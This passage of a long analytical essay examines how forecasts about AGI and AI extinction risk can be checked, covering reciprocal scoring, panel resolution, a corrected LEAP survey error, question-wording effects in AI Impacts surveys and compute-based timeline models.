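
Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Very few people have made precise forecasts decades ahead and had them checked. One of the few studies of such forecasts is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), in which Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage.

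The study gives some hope that knowledge can improve forecasts over 25 years, and that short-range results may show in which areas it does. But nuclear weapons spread slowly, and forecasters could study the countries that already had them. AGI would be new, and if it changes the economy and politics as its forecasters expect, it could change the conditions under which anyone had earned a good record.

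These records are also hard to apply to P(doom) because most of the disagreement is about how likely AGI is to cause extinction if it arrives, which they do not measure. In the XPT follow-up survey, the AI experts' probability of AGI by 2070 was only about 1.5 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction if it arrived was six times as high. If AI progress made a superforecaster certain of AGI by 2070, but she still thought it had a 1% chance of causing extinction, her estimate would be 1%, which is still lower than the 1.2% implied by the experts' answers.

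Karger says the tournament's debates about AI extinction centred on how fast AI would improve, whether developers could align it with human values, and whether people would choose to deploy dangerous systems. Benchmarks measure only the speed of improvement. The 38 resolved questions covered AI progress, energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so they did not test anyone's judgement about alignment or how governments and companies would respond to dangerous AI.

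Skill at predicting benchmarks may still be indirectly relevant. If AI improves faster than a forecaster expected, people will have less time to make it safe, and she might reasonably predict an earlier date for AGI and raise her estimate of its danger. But her record on benchmarks doesn't show how much the lost time matters, so she would need a separate argument for that.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he has, and the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he has not. The 2030 results will also let the organisers check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were still accurate over eight, and whether those people have different views about extinction.

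## Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts came from reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method as a way to pay forecasters within days instead of waiting for outcomes. An organiser recruits people with strong track records and splits them into two groups that work independently. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. The method also suits questions whose answers nobody can ever check, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

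### Why forecasters might answer honestly

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, without knowing one another's answers. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

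A set of answers is an equilibrium if no player can win more by changing only her own answer. The game has three simple equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each case, a player who changes her answer loses the prize, even if her new answer is better. Because the prize rewards agreement, players can agree on a lazy answer as easily as on a careful one.

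Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that anyone who does the work expects other careful people to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million, so Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium left.

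The conclusion does not quite follow. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, nobody wins, but neither can win by switching alone, because the other's 0 would still prevent a match. This is also an equilibrium, although both would prefer a different one. One honest player has even less influence under the payment rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, which uses the squared distance from the other team's median. If eleven members of Anna's team of twelve say 0, the team's median is 0 whatever she says. Forecasters need to believe that most of the other team will do the work, which is one reason to recruit only people with good records.

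The assumption that careful people will reach the same number is plausible for next month's oil price but harder to defend for AI. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the risk of extinction from AI, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight. A forecaster who had to predict the other group's median would need to know who was in that group.

A forecaster who disagrees with the others also has a reason to hide it. In a more formal model, Karger and colleagues assume that she cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is then an average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say, weighted by how much she cares about each. Suppose she puts a risk at 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should report

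0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

The conflict does not arise in the model itself. Everyone in it receives independent and unbiased information, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the others to differ from her in any particular direction.

### Other ways to use the crowd

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game, a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. They therefore have to choose by popular taste instead of their own.

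The psychologist Drazen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, to avoid rewarding conformity. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method favours answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say "yes" when the average prediction was 75%. "No" then got 40% of the answers when people had expected 25%, so the method picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works when the people who know the right answer also know that many others will get it wrong.

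*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews several methods for scoring forecasters against each other. Proxy scoring compares each person's forecast with the crowd's combined forecast, so forecasters don't have to answer an extra question. Surrogate scoring also starts from the crowd's forecast, but involves estimating how biased it is. In reciprocal scoring, the target is instead the median forecast of people who have been accurate before.

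### An experiment with known outcomes

Karger and colleagues first tested their method on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions about 30 June. The questions covered Covid-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a best estimate and four other figures to show their uncertainty.

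The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by predicting the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, on a scale where the unscored group's average is zero. Lower is better. The unscored group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised its average error.

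| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of all five figures | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both scored groups did better than the unscored group. The two scored groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, but the people scored on outcomes were significantly better when the researchers counted all five figures. Even for the best estimates, the true difference could be around 0.15, because each group's standard error was 0.05. That is most of the 0.19 by which scoring on outcomes beat no scoring.

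The design also favoured reciprocal scoring in ways that a question about AI extinction would not. The superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to predict those outcomes too. Participants were told that being accurate was their best way to win, while the unscored group was told to answer as they would in a conversation with friends. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast better when they try to match good forecasters who are trying to be right. Two groups that only had to match each other would not have even this indirect reason to predict the outcome.

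### Two teams agree about Covid-19

The second study tested this arrangement. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also predicted 2020 deaths if the government immediately introduced each of eleven policies or either of two combinations, and 2021 deaths under some of these. The difference between the forecasts with and without a policy was an estimate of the lives it would save. Nobody could observe the true number, so Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster according to how close their answers were to the other team's median.

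The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the most from a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which their forecasts suggested would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. They expected almost nothing that year from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Some later research supported the ranking, finding for instance that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

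The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against actual deaths, and they were much too low. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September of that year, 317,000 people had died. A forecaster who foresaw the 2021 death toll in August 2020 would almost certainly have lost money by reporting it.

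Agreement between the teams was therefore poor evidence of accuracy. They could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Forecasting deaths over the next 17 months, with new data every day, is also much easier than forecasting human extinction from AI by 2100. Neither study tested a question that would take decades to resolve and had almost no relevant data.

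### Shared bias, copying and private information

Karger and colleagues anticipated that a forecaster might suspect the other group of bias and report what she expected it to say rather than her own forecast. They reply that she would have little reason to suspect a group of people with strong records, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. This reply is weaker for AI, since both groups in the XPT underestimated its progress. A participant who foresaw the rapid progress and reported it would have scored badly against either group.

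After the Covid-19 tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Four people mentioned possible bias in the other group. The most common reason, chosen by seven, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

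Copying a median is even easier once it is published. A forecaster predicting what superforecasters will say about AI extinction can look up the XPT's 0.38% and repeat it. If both groups did this, they would agree perfectly without adding any evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputation, making them contribute to team discussions, and having outside judges grade their explanations. These measures would make copying more embarrassing, but repeating the published number would still be the safest way to score well.

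Private information creates a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few others read. If the other team is unlikely to find it, she does best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only

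0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

But if each person has a 1% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the whole team will miss it about 60% of the time. Much of the important evidence about AI is confidential, so an employee of an AI company who knew about an unreleased model could easily have evidence that other forecasters lack. Atanasov and Himmelstein give a related example in which 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters make the same forecast and one makes a very different one. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, while the other forecaster knows something useful. Scoring the forecasters by their distance from the crowd would rank her last.

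In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call peer scores a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They would consider the scores credible only where using them reduces noise or bias in forecasts, or helps predict real outcomes. They also propose asking forecasters to predict other people's forecasts alongside every long-range question. Forecasters would get quick feedback, and researchers could use short-range questions to check whether people who predict their peers' forecasts well also predict events well.

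### Who predicted the other forecasters in the XPT

The XPT put part of this plan into practice. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues reported in a later paper on the tournament that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

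People can predict a group's median forecast well simply because their own forecast is close to it. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that the lower estimates deserve more trust because the people who gave them predicted the group better. Suppose a group's median forecast of extinction is 1%, and everybody guesses a median halfway between their own forecast and the actual median, because they assume that others think somewhat as they do. A sceptic whose own forecast is 0.1% will guess 0.55% and miss by 0.45 percentage points, while a worried participant whose forecast is 25% will guess 13% and miss by 12 points.

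If the group's median had been 20%, the sceptic would have guessed about 10% and missed by 10 points, while the worried participant would have guessed 22.5% and missed by 2.5. The worried participant would now appear to be the better forecaster, although neither calculation depends on the actual danger from AI.

The result could still be evidence of skill. Participants had four months to read one another's arguments, and someone who misjudged what the others believed may not have been paying attention. The pattern held for every source of risk, but these results are not independent evidence, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. So far, the XPT's resolved questions have not shown that people with lower estimates are more accurate.

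### Peer scores as a test of skill

On ordinary questions, peer scores seem to identify good forecasters. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, found that they could pick out talented forecasters before any events resolved, by measuring how closely each person's forecasts resembled those of their peers. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked people to forecast events and then to predict the forecasts of an average participant and a superforecaster. People who predicted others' forecasts accurately also tended to forecast events accurately.

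Peer scores can measure skill more efficiently than scores based on real outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports this in a simulation and in a study where 894 people made forecasts and predicted other people's forecasts. This happens because a single outcome depends heavily on luck, while the average of many forecasts may be close to the true probability.

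Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster says 10% and another says 30%. The better forecaster will lose on the Brier score one time in ten, when the event happens, and she would need a few dozen such questions to be reasonably sure of winning overall. If the crowd says 12%, comparing both forecasts with the crowd's identifies her immediately. But if the crowd says 25%, the comparison favours the worse forecaster. If the crowd makes the same mistake on every question, adding questions will make the wrong result look more certain.

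Atanasov and Himmelstein rank peer-based measures second among five types of evidence of forecasting skill, behind past accuracy and ahead of people's behaviour on the forecasting platform, psychological tests and expertise. Peer-based measures are therefore useful for choosing forecasters when there is no time to build a track record. But researchers validated these measures by comparing them with accuracy on resolved questions, where crowds were usually sensible. They cannot yet do this for AI catastrophe.

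### Letting a panel decide

A survey can also ask forecasters to predict what a panel will say after seeing what happened. LEAP uses this method, called panel resolution, for some questions that have no agreed measurement. A dispute about one of these questions in November 2025 showed how easily the answers can be misread.

LEAP's survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the closest match to the world. LEAP's report misreported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the report, spotted the error, and titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

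titotal begins with a simpler question, the probability that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her answer should be

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

So she should say 36%, although she believes 23%. Even if the panel is unbiased, with a 10% chance of being wrong whichever answer is correct, she should say 28%.

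LEAP actually asked what share of panelists would call progress rapid, which need not equal the probability that it will be rapid. An expert certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. titotal points out that the best answer also depends on how LEAP scores it. Suppose another expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards forecasting the average, so she should say 36%. Under absolute error, she should say 20%, the share she expects if progress isn't rapid, because that is the more likely outcome.

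The same calculation can be run backwards. With these assumptions about the panel, an expert who says 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, since

0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23

If she expected 10% of panelists to be wrong in either case, her 23% would imply a belief of about 16%. It would imply a belief of 23% only if she expected every panelist to be right.

Many respondents probably did not answer the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The report made a similar mistake, describing the question one way in the main text and another in a footnote. The 23% figure alone therefore cannot establish what the experts believed about rapid progress.

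The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute also accepted Bouchard's point that "rapid" only had to be the closest of the three scenarios, so panelists could choose it even if not everything in its description had happened.

The institute defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could not be scored. Karger also argued that the format can separate a person's own views from the panel's. If Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens, researchers can still usefully ask him what the other experts will say and reward him for getting it right.

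titotal agreed that some questions should be scorable, but replied that one answer cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone might say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or because she thinks the panelists will answer at random. titotal would ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, then ask what the panel is likely to say, perhaps separately for each scenario. Only the questions about the panel could be scored, but the direct question would show what the experts believe. This seems better than the original, at the cost of a longer survey.

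Karger also objected that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a few of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

A majority of LEAP's panel will settle its 2026 question about AGI. This avoids the confusion over shares, but the answers are still forecasts of the panel's opinion. If experts expect the panel to take three years to recognise AGI, their median date of 2050 would mean they expect AGI itself in about 2047. If they expect the panel to mistake impressive systems for AGI, they may expect AGI later than 2050.

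The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists works in the same way, except that one person decides instead of a panel. The superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050, which seemed hard to reconcile with their 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They could still reach 21% if they thought that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, and that Bostrom had a 90% chance of saying it exists if it does and a 13% chance of saying so if it doesn't.

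One important advantage of panel resolution over reciprocal scoring is that the panel votes after seeing how AI has developed. Someone who understands AI progress better should therefore be better at predicting how a panel will vote in 2040. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict one another's opinions today, which later events can't inform. Panel resolution does not have this advantage for forecasts of human extinction, because no panel would survive to vote.

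## Survey experiments on how wording changes the answer

LEAP's question about AI scenarios caused trouble partly because respondents read it in different ways. Researchers can study such problems by dividing respondents into groups at random and asking each group the same question in different words. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so in a large survey, people reporting settled beliefs should give nearly the same answers to both versions. If the answers are far apart, at least one group was not reporting a settled belief.

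Like a coherence check, this test can be done before the outcome is known. A gap between the answers to two wordings shows that opinions are unstable only if both wordings describe the same event, because people should give different answers about different events.

### Years or probabilities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an experiment that AI Impacts ran within its October 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked 875 people how many years it would take for the chance that such machines exist to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked another 837 for the chance that they would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

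People asked to name years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those asked to name probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Someone who expects a 50% chance after 17 years should give slightly more than 50% for 20 years, but the second group's combined forecast for 20 years was well below that.

This is close to a pure effect of wording, since both groups saw the same definition and were randomly assigned to a version. Some of the gap may come from the calculation. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If somebody gave a 30% chance within 40 years, the researchers had to read the 50% date off the curve, whereas people in the other group stated that date themselves. The wording may also matter because asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that such a year exists, although respondents could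 write "never".

The version that asked for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts combines the two versions into its published date, which moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Wording cannot explain that 13-year change, even though it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the versions, because both surveys used both versions. Among people who had to name years, the 50% date also moved about 12 years closer. Changes between surveys with the same wording are therefore more trustworthy than the dates themselves.

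### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

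| Survey | Respondents (tasks, occupations) | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259, 97 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461, 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714, 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, they should be able to do every occupation first, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job. A real difference between the two events would therefore lead to earlier dates for occupations, but respondents gave later ones.

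The questions also differed in other ways, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains only part of the gap, though anyone who feared a world war could reasonably give a later date for occupations. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. They gave only a 10% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2037. Disruption alone could lower 30% to 10% only if respondents thought it had about a two-thirds chance of happening within 14 years.

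Before answering the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made a long wait easier to imagine. People asked about "every task" may have thought of typical tasks. If so, the gap between the two groups' answers is a wording effect, but the experiment changed too many things at once to separate this from the effect of the instruction about disruption.

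### Four questions about catastrophe

The same researchers were more consistent about extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The questions were about future AI advances in general, humans failing to control advanced AI, and AI advances within the next 100 years.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Share who said 10% or more |
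|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Failure to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

It makes sense that the answers were lower for the next 100 years, because a deadline rules out some of the ways the event could happen. Asking about loss of control should not have produced higher answers, since losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. But the gap of four percentage points is only about 1.7 standard errors in samples of this size, so it could be due to chance.

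The medians, 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, make the difference look larger. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share saying 10% or more passes one half. This also affects comparisons between surveys. Portfolio reports that the median for AI advances in general rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Across all three questions, the share of researchers who said at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

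Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% of them gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more, although it could include disasters other than extinction. Dividing the probability among five outcomes may have lowered the figure, but this question also differed from the others because it assumed that such machines would exist.

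Some changes in wording made no detectable difference. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the 2023 respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost identical. Perhaps more researchers already had an opinion about the priority of safety work than about the year when machines will be able to do everything.

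### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed college graduates for the XPT. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent said 5%, or 1 in 20. Other respondents had to give odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, though another account of the survey gives 1 in 30 million. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues cite a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude.

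Both versions asked about the same event, so the difference in answers came entirely from how the institute asked. It is not clear which part of the change mattered most. Someone giving a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest natural answer, while "1 in X" makes it easy to add zeros. The examples could also have pulled people's answers towards the odds they showed. Separating these explanations would require one group that gave odds without examples and another that gave percentages with examples.

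An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the team had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament but not much about this effect, and that its size had surprised them all. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held well-thought-out views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

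This is plausible, and the XPT provides some indirect support. Both groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, so they were willing to use very small percentages. But this does not show what they would have said about AI if the institute had asked for odds. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment on these groups, although the institute has started a project on forecasting low probabilities.

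AI researchers gave different answers when asked to name years instead of probabilities, despite their expertise. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' technical training may make them less sensitive than the public to examples of unlikely events. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If experience with small probabilities mainly taught people to give lower numbers, we would expect the first group's estimates to be lower. But people who are already worried may also think about the subject more, so this comparison is weak evidence of how either group would respond to another format.

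### The "slow progress" scenario in LEAP

Yarrow Bouchard had complained about the scenarios in LEAP's scenario question before finding the error in how LEAP reported it. In a comment on titotal's explanation of the error, Bouchard calls the problem with the scenarios the primary issue.

The least advanced of the three scenarios, "slow progress", is set at the end of 2030. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can review almost any research literature as well as a capable PhD student, write a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. The AI also has to be roughly as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

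Bouchard considers this AGI or close to it, and argues that calling it "slow" makes faster progress seem normal. This would be an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a value they have been shown. Respondents could not choose anything slower. Bouchard also points out that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect household robots of this kind until mid-2032.

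"Nearly AGI" seems too strong, because in the slow scenario people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs and AI cannot write a good novel without heavy rewriting. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "slow" also covered any slower future, since only the closest match counted. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. The author added that a short list of scenarios could not cover every possibility and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range.

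Anchoring could occur even if everyone understood the instructions. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow" in 2030 and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves about half for the middle option. This may be because people often favour the middle of a scale they are given, or because the experts thought moderate progress most likely, and one set of answers is not enough to tell which.

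No experiment has measured the size of the effect. The institute could run one by giving half the panel a different set of scenarios, in which "slow" means hardly any improvement since 2025, and then asking everyone the same separate question about AI in 2030. LEAP has just over 300 experts, so each version would get about 150. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

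2.8 × 20 × √(2/150) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. The author said that LEAP already includes framing tests and that the institute will publish the results.

### Who answers the surveys

Even perfectly worded questions can give misleading results if the respondents are unrepresentative. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted 18,459 working email addresses of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 15% responded. Portfolio reports a 10% response rate for the 2024 survey. Critics have suggested that researchers who are not worried about AI may not bother to open the survey.

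Nonresponse could in principle make the survey's results very wrong. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone contacted would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have done the same, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers alone cannot rule them out.

Katja Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The 2023 invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people would be less likely to accept or refuse because of their views on risk, though the invitations also linked to earlier surveys. Respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Almost everyone who started the survey finished it.

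Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics were not significantly related to people's forecasts.

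Forecasts also differed by region. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others, and made up about 39% of those whose region was known. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise their share to about 46%. If the two definitions of region roughly match, that would bring the combined date forward by 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year, which is much smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings.

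These checks cannot detect whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones with similar backgrounds. Grace and colleagues have some evidence against a large bias of this kind. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of machines smarter than people. People with a longstanding interest in these questions therefore did not dominate the survey.

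The choice of whom to invite can also bias a survey, and even a perfect response rate would not fix that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the same concern as Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about AI. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented, although they know the most about unreleased models. LEAP recruits some of these staff directly, but its public panel has a different selection problem. The panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and weighting their answers to match the US population does not correct for that.

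### Which wording is more accurate

A wording experiment can show that an estimate depends on how the question is worded, but not which wording gives the more accurate answer. The two versions of AI Impacts' question produced dates of 2040 and 2057, which AI Impacts combined into 2047. That is a sensible compromise only if the true date is likely to lie between the two. Surveying more people would not help, because averaging does not remove a bias that the wording introduces into everyone's answers.

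Other evidence sometimes favours one version of a question. The college graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause is about 600 times lower than the XPT participants' estimate of about 1 in 25,000 for natural causes alone. If the XPT estimate is even roughly right, the odds format produced an answer that was much too low. But 5% may be too high, since the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%.

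Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years estimated for machines to do every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. But the estimate comes from the same respondents, and human-level performance in most areas of research would not mean that machines could do everything.

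AI Impacts asked about shorter-term milestones, such as folding laundry, in both the years version and the probabilities version, so researchers can score each version separately as AI reaches the milestones. The years version gives earlier dates, so it was probably closer on the nine milestones that, by Alexander's count, came sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. In the 2016 survey, some forecasts were too early and others too late, so neither version has an obvious advantage there.

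## Examining the models behind the numbers

Few of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have thought much about when AI will match people, which may be why rewording the question can shift their predicted dates by 17 years. Some forecasters instead publish the calculation behind a date or a P(doom), and critics can judge the calculation without waiting for the outcome.

A good calculation starts from a clearly defined event. Readers can trace each input to data or a stated guess, and dispute it. The forecaster reports how the answer changes under other plausible assumptions, and says what evidence would change her mind. She also tests the model on data she did not use to build it, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of past data.

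### From brains to benchmarks

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a forecast known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, then forecast when somebody could afford that much. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median date was 2050 for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

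Other people could replace Cotra's inputs with their own. Hadshar reports that using the XPT superforecasters' figures for some inputs, while keeping the same estimate of the computing power required, lowers the chance that this much computing power will be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Cotra said she expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when other obstacles might remain, and understate it after several decades, when people might have found a different route. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

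A later model by Tom Davidson kept the comparison with the brain and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040, and that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. New data can shift such a model's forecast by about a decade, but they do not test its main assumption, that the brain is a good guide to what AGI needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a simpler comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999.

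### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate from what AI can already do. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is narrower than AGI and easier to define, but it is as hard to observe as the group's superhuman AI researcher.

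The simplest version of the method has three steps. The forecaster takes METR's latest time horizon, guesses how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, and works out when the trend will get there. In March 2026, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The number of doublings required is

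log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

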